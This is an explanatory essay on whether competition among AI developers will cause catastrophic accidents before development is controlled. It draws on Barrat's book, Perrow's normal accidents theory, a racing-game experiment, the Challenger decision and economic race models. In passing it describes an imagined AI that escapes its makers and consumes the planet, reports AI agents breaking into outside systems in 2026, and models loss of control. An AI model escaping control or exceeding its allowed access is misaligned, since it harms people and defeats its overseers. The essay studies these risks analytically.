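# Will competition in AI cause catastrophic accidents before development is controlled, and what could prevent them?

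## The prediction of accidents before control

An AI accident is harm that an artificial intelligence system causes without its developer intending it. The harm can be as minor as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy or as serious as a death on the road, and some researchers think it could one day be far larger. Since the early 2010s, a number of them have argued that competition makes such accidents more likely, because companies and governments rushing to build more capable systems have less time to check that those systems are safe. James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, made this argument to a general audience in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. He expected accidents to happen before the technology was controlled, if it ever was.

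Much of the disagreement over that prediction comes from how its terms are defined. Accidents exclude deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster using an AI tool to clone someone's voice. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An accident is catastrophic if it causes mass deaths or damage on the scale of a national disaster. Development is controlled when developers may proceed only after meeting stated safety conditions, and someone else can check that they have met them. Development is not controlled if a company writes its own rules and checks its own compliance, even if the rules are good.

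### Barrat's argument

Barrat wrote, "Psychologically and commercially, the stage is set for a disaster" (p. 236). John (2016) quotes this line in a sceptical review, *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*.

Barrat predicted in an interview for Smithsonian magazine, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, that a virtual human brain at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history. He said Google, IBM, several smaller companies and DARPA, the American military's research agency, were among those racing to build one.

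For a race to develop, the prize must be rich and coming second must be much worse than coming first. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* derived the latter condition from self-improvement. Its opening chapter follows an imaginary system that rewrites its own program every few minutes and gains 3 per cent in intelligence each time. These gains compound, so about 234 rewrites multiply the starting level by a thousand. In the story this takes two days, or about one rewrite every twelve minutes. A rival a week behind would have lost. But Barrat made up the 3 per cent, so the arithmetic explains why a competitor might believe in a decisive first-mover advantage without showing that one exists.

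Secrecy adds to the pressure. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, Barrat reported that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge compares the AI race to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. In Barrat's account, the AI race lacks the common-sense restraints of that stand-off, and because no competitor will know who is ahead, each will assume that another is.

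The psychological half is based on his conversations with people in the field. Some thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Others held DARPA contracts and preferred not to raise matters they considered political. He also blamed normalcy bias, the tendency to carry on as usual while a disaster develops. Only a minority of the AI builders he had spoken to had read any of the research on the dangers of what they were building (p. 158, quoted by John). This evidence comes from interviews by one author with a strong view, and it cannot show how common these attitudes were.

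Barrat wrote about disasters of very different sizes. The smaller kind would happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He saw "a high chance of painful mistakes on the way to AGI" (page 172), and expected people to suffer the consequences well before they understood the cause. He also wrote of crashes in which "almost unknowable machines" make human intervention futile (page 95). The larger kind is human extinction. In the opening chapter, an AI system escapes its makers and, without ill will, uses the planet's matter, including people, for its own purposes. That would also be an accident, since nobody intended it.

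The prediction that accidents will come before control can only apply to accidents that humanity survives, because a government can pass a law after a painful mistake but not after extinction. Where extinction was the risk, Barrat pleaded for control to come first. He ended his book by warning, in the paragraph that opens the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. Machine*, that humanity will have "just one chance" to get on with beings more intelligent than itself.

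In *What Do Bhopal And Chernobyl Have To Do With Artificial Intelligence?*, Barrat took his evidence for the forecast from industrial history. He wrote that the way to make money is to drop restraints and race ahead, and that stewardship lags far behind innovation. His examples were the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

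Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima are awkward examples for an argument about competition. Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station with no commercial rival. The Bhopal plant was losing money, which gave its managers a reason to save on maintenance, but they were not hurrying to be first. Fukushima's reactors melted down in 2011 in a country that had licensed and inspected nuclear plants for decades, so the problem there was weak control, not a lack of control. The three cases support a more modest claim, that an industry can know its plant is dangerous and still wait for a disaster before it changes its practice.

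### The remedies he discussed

Barrat gave remedies much less room. An acquaintance of his, who wrote a generally warm review of *Our Final Invention* for Scientific American, counted about half a chapter on what anyone could do. Barrat said more about remedies in interviews and essays.

Several of his proposals concern institutions. He wanted AI developers to hold a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, where biologists in the 1970s agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. He also wanted a standing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but with corporations as partners, where developers would share ideas about security. He called for ethical oversight, at the cost of a fraction of the profits, and for a science of understanding and monitoring intelligent machines before such machines exist. He wanted public awareness to push governments and companies to adopt these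 proposals.

Barrat's other proposals concern the machines themselves. One was "scaffolding", an idea from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in which developers build a modest AI that they can prove safe, use it to help design a more capable one that is also provably safe, and repeat. Another was to give machines a moral sense that makes them value human life. Barrat called this the obvious solution but doubted it, because people disagree about when life begins and what it is worth, and their answers change over time.

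Barrat recognized that competition discourages the cooperation his institutional remedies require. He told Smithsonian magazine that Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets, and that the US Department of Defense would not want to open its laboratories to China. The book also quotes Vinge, who held that automation gives such a great competitive advantage that outlawing it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first.

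Scientific American's reviewer was more hopeful, arguing that destroying humanity is in nobody's interest. That argument is reasonable for extinction, which would kill the developer too, but much weaker for the painful mistakes along the way, where a company may collect the profit while other people bear most of the harm.

### Four claims to test

Barrat's argument needs four steps, though he did not set it out that way. Each can be wrong even if the other three are right.

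1. Competition reduces safety work. To support this, a case has to show that a developer dropped or shortened some safety work and that a rival's progress was a reason. Plain carelessness is not enough.
2. Reduced safety work causes accidents. The missing work must be work that would probably have caught the fault.
3. The accidents come before controlled development. This is partly a matter of dates, but a rule on paper that no outsider can check does not count as control.
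4. Some of the accidents are catastrophic. A string of small accidents leaves this open, and so does a near miss, however alarming.

None of the four claims requires a machine with a mind of its own, so a reader who rejects everything Barrat wrote about superintelligence still has to answer them. A 2014 blog review of his book, also titled *Our Final Invention*, illustrates this. The reviewer doubted that AGI was near and thought only a conscious being could plot against humanity, but accepted that national and corporate competition rewards speed over safety. He also allowed that unconscious systems could cause plenty of trouble through glitches or by relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen objective.

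Other critics objected to his method. John, who shared many of Barrat's worries, called the book a rhetorical tract, written to persuade rather than to investigate. This criticism has some merit. The phrase "a high chance of painful mistakes" gives no number, date or threshold, so almost any bad event could seem to confirm it.

The more damaging objection is probably Berke's, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay for an American military journal. She wrote that Barrat neglected technologies that people feared but that did not end in disaster. Her examples were nuclear weapons and space travel, where deliberate cooperation, technical limits and safeguards prevented the worst predicted outcomes. Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima were all disasters, so a list of them leaves out such cases.

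The objection predates the AI debate. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had produced close calls in the United States but no catastrophes. In a review, Lowrance framed their question as whether Americans had simply been lucky or had been kept safe partly by deliberate protection. If deliberate protection prevented catastrophes, then control can arrive in time, and a test of Barrat's prediction has to count the catastrophes that were averted as well as those that happened.

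### Normal accidents

Accidents can also be explained without a race. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents even when every part is reasonably well made and every operator tries to do the job well. Two properties cause this. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can halt the process or work around a failure.

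Perrow gives an everyday example. Someone has a job interview across town. Their coffee pot cracks, and making coffee another way takes time. In the rush they leave their keys inside the flat and the door locks. A friend has the spare key, the neighbour's car has broken down, and the buses are on strike, so every taxi is taken. The person misses the interview. No single failure is serious, and the person had backups for most of them, but the backups failed together. Two of them, the bus and the taxi, depended on each other in a way people don't normally think about.

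Perrow's argument applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. That excludes a university, which is complex but loosely coupled because a cancelled lecture can wait until next week, and a dam, which is tightly coupled but fairly simple. In systems with both properties, Perrow thought operators had conflicting needs. They need freedom to improvise, because no manual covers the surprise, but they also need strict central procedure, because there is no time to improvise. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

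The main reply came from researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they studied organisations that ran hazardous systems of this sort with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they called high-reliability organisations. Staff train continually and treat small errors as warnings, and several people watch the same operation. Whoever is closest to a problem takes on the authority to deal with it, so a junior sailor who sees a danger on a carrier's deck can stop a landing. On this view, management can make up for a dangerous structure.

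Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses in an organisation that had every reason to be careful, which supported Perrow's theory. However, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, concludes from Perrow's book that better incentives and competent management could make many of the systems it describes safer, even if they cannot eliminate normal accidents.

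For competition in AI, the most important fact about the Berkeley studies is that the organisations they examined did not have to race competitors. A navy does not lose customers when it halts a landing, and air traffic controllers have no rival who will open the same airspace a month earlier. The habits that kept these organisations safe took time and money, and they had enough of both. Barrat doubted that a company in a race could keep such habits.

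In *Viewpoint*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied Perrow's framework to AI. They describe today's systems as highly complex and becoming more so, while companies build them into more and more products. AI closely fits the framework's description of complexity. Barrat had also noticed that the inputs and outputs of an artificial neural network are visible, but nobody understands what happens in between.

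Coupling varies much more. If a person reads a chatbot's answer and thinks before acting on it, there is slack in the system. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, removes much of that slack because it doesn't wait for anyone between steps. AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. If thousands of businesses rely on one model, they also share its faults, and a fault may affect many of them before anyone detects it.

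Perrow's theory supports Barrat's prediction that accidents will come before control, but weakens his claim that competition will cause them. It gives a reason to expect accidents that nobody foresaw and that no rule yet prohibits. But if the structure of the systems produces these accidents, an unhurried laboratory with no competitors would eventually have them too. Competition could still contribute indirectly, by pushing developers to connect systems sooner and remove human oversight. To attribute a particular accident to competition, one would therefore have to show that it would not have happened without the race.

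### Who expects such accidents now

Barrat's later book, which Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion* introduces, again warns of machines that surpass people and that their makers do not fully understand. Perhaps more telling, a mainstream computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, has made a similar forecast. He warned in the Guardian in February 2026 that the commercial rush to release AI products had made a Hindenburg-style disaster a real risk. The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned at Lakehurst, New Jersey, in 1937. The fire killed 36 people and ended the passenger airship business.

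The Hindenburg fire killed thirty-six people, too few to count as a national disaster, but the publicity was enough to quickly destroy confidence in a whole technology. Someone could therefore agree entirely with Wooldridge's comparison and still think a catastrophic accident unlikely.

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its questions covered the effects of AI in general, not only accidents before development is controlled. It asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, and the median answer gave 5 per cent to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It also asked for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5 per cent, but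 the mean was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

A third version named a specific cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems, and its median was 10 per cent. This is inconsistent with the other answers, since a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different respondents saw different versions, and the wording evidently affected the answers. The figures show that many specialists take the worst case seriously, but they are poor evidence for Barrat's forecast because none of the questions covered competition, smaller accidents, or whether harm would come before control.

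The sceptics include prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that regulating AI research for fear of such dangers was like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. On this view, engineers make a machine safe as they build it, and can't do so before anyone has a design. The argument is serious, but the history of jets only partly supports it. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, broke up in flight twice in early 1954, and investigators learned about metal fatigue from the wreckage. Flying did become very safe, but some of the lessons that made it so came from crashes. LeCun's analogy therefore allows for accidents before AI is controlled, though it implies that people could recover from them.

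Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the broadest version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). (By "normal" they mean ordinary, like electricity and the internet, and not "normal" in Perrow's sense.) They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they distinguish progress in AI methods from the use of those methods in the economy. They expect use to spread over decades because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. They argue that this leaves time for regulators and for ordinary safety engineering.

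They also doubt that competition always erodes safety, because customers and regulators can punish careless firms. They cite self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind. Whether this happens depends largely on who pays for an accident and how soon. A car maker's failures are visible and easy to trace to the maker, but this is less clearly true of a general-purpose model used in thousands of other products.

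Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun but is far more worried about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asked how colleagues who are generally rational and share humanist values could disagree so strongly. He looked for part of the explanation in psychology, starting with his own.

### What incident counts measure

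Counts of reported AI incidents can't settle whether catastrophic accidents will come before control. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, gives 233 reported incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports.

This count doesn't show whether AI became safer for each unit of use, because it doesn't account for how much AI was used. If use doubled between the two years, 55 per cent more incidents would mean about 22 per cent fewer per unit of use. If use grew by only a quarter, incidents per unit of use would have risen. The count also rises when journalists take more interest in AI, because they report events that would have passed unnoticed a few years earlier.

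The number of incidents in the database also doesn't measure severity, because an embarrassing chatbot answer and a death each count as one. The database includes deliberate misuse, such as faked videos of real people, which is not accidental. It omits most near misses, because a company that catches a dangerous fault in its own laboratory has little reason to make it public. Aviation authorities can publish accidents per million flights because they know the number of flights, but AI developers hold most of the equivalent figures for AI.

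## An experiment on how people behave when they fall behind in a race

Barrat's evidence that rivalry makes developers careless came from conversations with them. A game with real money can test part of this claim more directly, because the researchers set the prize and the dangers and record every choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such a game online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired players and asked each to act for a company racing a competitor to "technological supremacy".

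### The rules of the race

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid players in experimental currency units (ECUs), worth two pence each. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 ECU each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore paid more in any round, whatever the other player chose.

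A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan a final sprint. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 ECUs, and tied players split the prize.

Playing Unsafe risked a "setback" that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

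Here is an invented five-round race under the 60 per cent cap. All the figures are running totals.

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's ECUs | B's ECUs | A's steps | B's steps | A's risk | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
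| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 7.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5 | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 8.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6 | 36% | 24% |

A wins by half a step and holds 108.4 ECUs, but has a 36 per cent chance of losing them all, so A's winnings are worth about 69 ECUs on average. B keeps 6.6 ECUs and faces no risk. If A had played Safe in round 4, the race would have ended in a tie worth about 43 ECUs on average to each player. Playing Unsafe instead gains A about 26 ECUs on average and costs B about 37.

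Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 ECUs each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 under the 10 per cent cap, 27 under the 60 per cent cap and 7 under the 90 per cent cap. At the two higher caps, both players would do better if both always chose Safe. But if one player is sure to play Safe throughout, the other needs only one Unsafe move to win. In a nine-round race under the 60 per cent cap, that move carries a risk of less than 7 per cent and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 ECUs to about 103.

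### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses in May 2024, before they collected any data, and the results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time under both the 60 per cent and 90 per cent caps, though the researchers had expected safer play under the 90 per cent cap. They had also expected a person's general taste for risk to predict how they raced. To measure it, they had each player pick one of six coin-flip gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 ECUs to a toss between 2 and 70. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

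The researchers added the 10 per cent cap after the first results surprised them. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, but the summary table and the regressions both show an increase. The lower risk may explain it, but the groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble.

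After both hypotheses failed, the researchers looked at what had happened earlier in each race. They used logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards, to estimate how much each circumstance multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe). The table converts the main coefficients into these multipliers, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

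| Circumstance | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent just played Unsafe, simpler model | 2.4 | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| Opponent just played Unsafe, fullest model | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Opponent just played Unsafe, preregistered model | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.8 |
| Player one step further ahead, after both played Safe, fullest model | 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.996 |
| Player opened the race with Unsafe, fullest model | 1.2 | 0.99 to 1.6 |

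A player's choice was most clearly associated with the opponent's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent as after a Safe one, so a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would choose it about 70 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one. The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model, though. The preregistered model, which accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of Unsafe play, gives a much smaller estimate that just misses the usual threshold for significance.

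The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but the interval runs from almost no effect to a cut of 44 per cent. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each extra step of lead instead raised the odds by an estimated 19 per cent or so. In the simpler model, which averages over these situations, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. That may be because people who like playing Unsafe tend to get ahead. The data better support the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking than the idea that trailing makes them reckless.

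Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading any of these figures as cause and effect, because each choice depended on the whole race up to that point and the analysis can't isolate the effect of a single move.

They then built a simulation in which players drift towards whichever strategies earn more. Two strategies were to always play Safe and to always play Unsafe. Two others opened with Safe or Unsafe respectively, then copied the opponent's last move. Under the 10 per cent cap, always playing Unsafe did best. Under the 60 per cent cap, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy, and under the 90 per cent cap it was to open with Safe and then copy. At the highest cap, Unsafe play almost disappeared when simulated players responded strongly to earnings, but real players still chose it more than half the time. The simulation came closest to real players' behaviour when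 the researchers assumed that people respond only weakly to differences in earnings, so it explains that behaviour only loosely.

### How far the result carries over to AI companies

Every player in the experiment had a rival. Without players who developed the technology alone, for the same prize and with the same risk of a setback, the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition itself. The results are evidence about how people react to each other once a race has started. Testing Barrat's claim that competition reduces safety work would also require a comparison with people working alone.

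The players were also members of the public, with an average age of 28, who spent about twenty minutes on the study and competed for a £2 prize. People who run AI laboratories know far more about the dangers, and they have investors, reputations to protect, and fortunes at stake. It isn't obvious whether these differences would make them more or less careful than the players.

The game differs most from AI development in who suffers when something goes wrong. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. Under the 90 per cent cap, a player could expect to earn more by deliberately staying half a step behind, because the loser kept a small sum and the winner would probably lose everything. Coming second would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. A company that caused one would bear only part of the damage, which gives it less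 reason for caution than the players had. Some people take more care when they might hurt others, but the game did not test this.

### Growing used to a fault

The players saw their current risk on the screen throughout the race, whereas engineers usually have to estimate risk, and their estimates can drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring, and hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

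Vaughan used official records and interviews to trace the decision back over several years. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the O-rings, but engineers found that it had after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that they understood the damage and that a second seal provided a backup, and accepted the risk. Later flights came back with damaged seals, some worse than before. Each safe return seemed to confirm the earlier judgement, so the engineers came to accept more damage. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

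On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed the rules, and that years of pressure over budgets and schedules had already shaped what everyone involved regarded as normal. She disagreed with the many people who had concluded that the managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

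If she is right, the effect of competition on safety may be hard to detect. An investigator who looks for the meeting at which a company chose speed over safety may find only a series of small decisions that each looked reasonable. A developer that shortens its tests for one product and sees no harm has a reason to shorten them again for the next, even though one good outcome is weak evidence about the risk of a rare failure.

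The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 strengthened Vaughan's case. Foam insulation had broken off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem until a piece fatally damaged the wing. But both examples come from disasters that investigators studied afterwards. Organisations also relax standards that really were too strict, and those decisions get much less study. The process also doesn't require a rival. NASA competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites, but much of the pressure came from its own promises about how often the shuttle would fly.

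### The belief that somebody else will build it

People inside AI companies often describe a more conscious kind of pressure, in which they see the danger but think that stopping would only let someone worse take the lead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post quoted by TheWrap that his former colleagues understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes.

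Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the video generator Sora, has described how OpenAI came to pursue recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. According to HeadTopics' *耳を疑った……元OpenAI”中の人“が暴露する「AI競争」の裏側*, a short Japanese news summary, people inside OpenAI had regarded this work as dangerous, but the company made it a central goal after Anthropic moved first. If that is accurate, a rival's progress changed what a leading laboratory chose to build. But this is one former employee's account, reported secondhand, and OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as the work becoming technically feasible. DePue also describes a change of goal, which is different from dropping a safety test.

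According to the two accounts, Anthropic's staff raced because they didn't trust anyone else to get there first, and OpenAI sped up because Anthropic was ahead. Each company could then point to the other as proof that it had been right to hurry.

The feeling is evidently common. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* reported that 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a joint statement in July 2026. It described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. So many signatures from competing firms are better evidence that the belief is widespread than one resignation post is. They are weaker evidence that the belief is true, since it is also convenient for a company's leaders to think that competition forced their decisions.

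AI developers also have other motives. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers were driven partly by the thought that somebody else would do it if they didn't (openparliament.ca). He also cited the desire to make "tons of money" and, for some, the wish to bring a new species into existence. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that some staff at the two companies suspect their own leaders of caring too much about winning.

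The argument justifies joining a race only if the rival, left alone, would arrive about as soon and behave no better. That is doubtful when rivals react to each other. A company that speeds up because it expects its competitor to do so may cause the competitor to speed up. Similarly, players in the experiment tended to follow an opponent's Unsafe move with one of their own.

The belief can also persist after the facts stop supporting it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, who compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944,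 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

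## Economic models of competing laboratories

An economic model can isolate the effect of competition, which the experiment could not, because a modeler can remove the rival from the equations and solve them again. But every result depends on the model's assumptions. In each model below, competition can lead companies to take more risk than they would choose together. The models differ on how much more risk they take, whether one cautious company can slow the others, and whether it helps for rivals to know more about each other.

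### A race in which teams choose their precautions

In the same year as Barrat's book, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams to build the first truly powerful AI. Their model has five ingredients:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Luck sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety (s) is the team's own choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
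- Hostility (e) is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is n.
- Information covers what the teams know before they choose: nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

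Suppose two teams (n = 2) have a hostility e of 1 and a maximum capability µ of 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk of disaster in those cases is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n) = 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.

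If each team knows only its own capability, the formula becomes s = c/(e × n − e + 1), which is c/2 here. Weaker teams take fewer precautions because they need to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer wants to overtake it, which happens when s equals the gap in capability divided by e. With a hostility of 1, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it would give up every precaution to win, and the leader's s can be no larger than its lead in capability.

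If the two teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, the stronger team wins in all three cases. Its chance of causing a disaster is 25 per cent if neither team knows either capability, 40 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 70 per cent if both are public.

The formulas give these averages over all possible capabilities, with the maximum still at 1.5:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
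|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The first column shows most clearly why extra teams raise the risk. Each of five equally matched teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom has to face the consequences of its own carelessness, yet cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams.

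Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, and the winner from a large field is unlikely to be weak. With a hostility of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. When the maximum is high, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team could gain by neglecting safety.

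Nobody has measured hostility or maximum capability for real companies, so these percentages show only the direction of each effect. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't observe a rival slowing down and then respond, which matters a great deal for the result about information.

### How fast three laboratories would go

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between three laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and gives results in months and percentages. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

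Each laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed the split is 45, 50 and 5 per cent. The main version of the model fixes the safety share, so a laboratory chooses only how to divide the rest between customers and capability research. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratory chooses, and extra research brings diminishing returns, so cutting the capability research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

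The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. A catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Gan's equation for the hazard is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the AI, from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The term h(F) is the danger of having such a capable system at all, and it builds up every month. The term k(F) × speed is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5 per cent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. The hazard over the whole period adds up to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds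 to an H of about 1.39.

Going slowly therefore exposes the laboratories to the danger for more months, but they reach each level of capability knowing more about safety. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and neither a racing laboratory nor a regulator using this model would slow down. Gan set the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If safety research is much less productive than that, delay would help less.

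The laboratories go too fast for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all three, so a laboratory that speeds up bears only a third of the expected loss it causes. Second, a laboratory gains from arriving first. One that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, up from one in three. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this head start, because one laboratory wins the prize in any case and the leader's better chance comes at its rivals' expense.

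Gan compares the two reasons by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, meaning one limit on research that binds every laboratory, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because it just covers the cost of receiving profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 again covers the cost of delayed profits, 0.005 arises because the laboratory ignores the other laboratories' losses, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

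The table shows the consequences for the race. The figure of 37 months in its second row comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three that count all the harm from their own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
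| Three whose prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Computing power grows nearly 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end a research share of just 0.06 per cent is more than all the computing power the laboratory owned at the start. The result depends on companies continuing to buy chips at this pace for almost six years while doing hardly any capability research. A delay of at most a year is easier to imagine, but the probability of catastrophe is then still 47 per cent.

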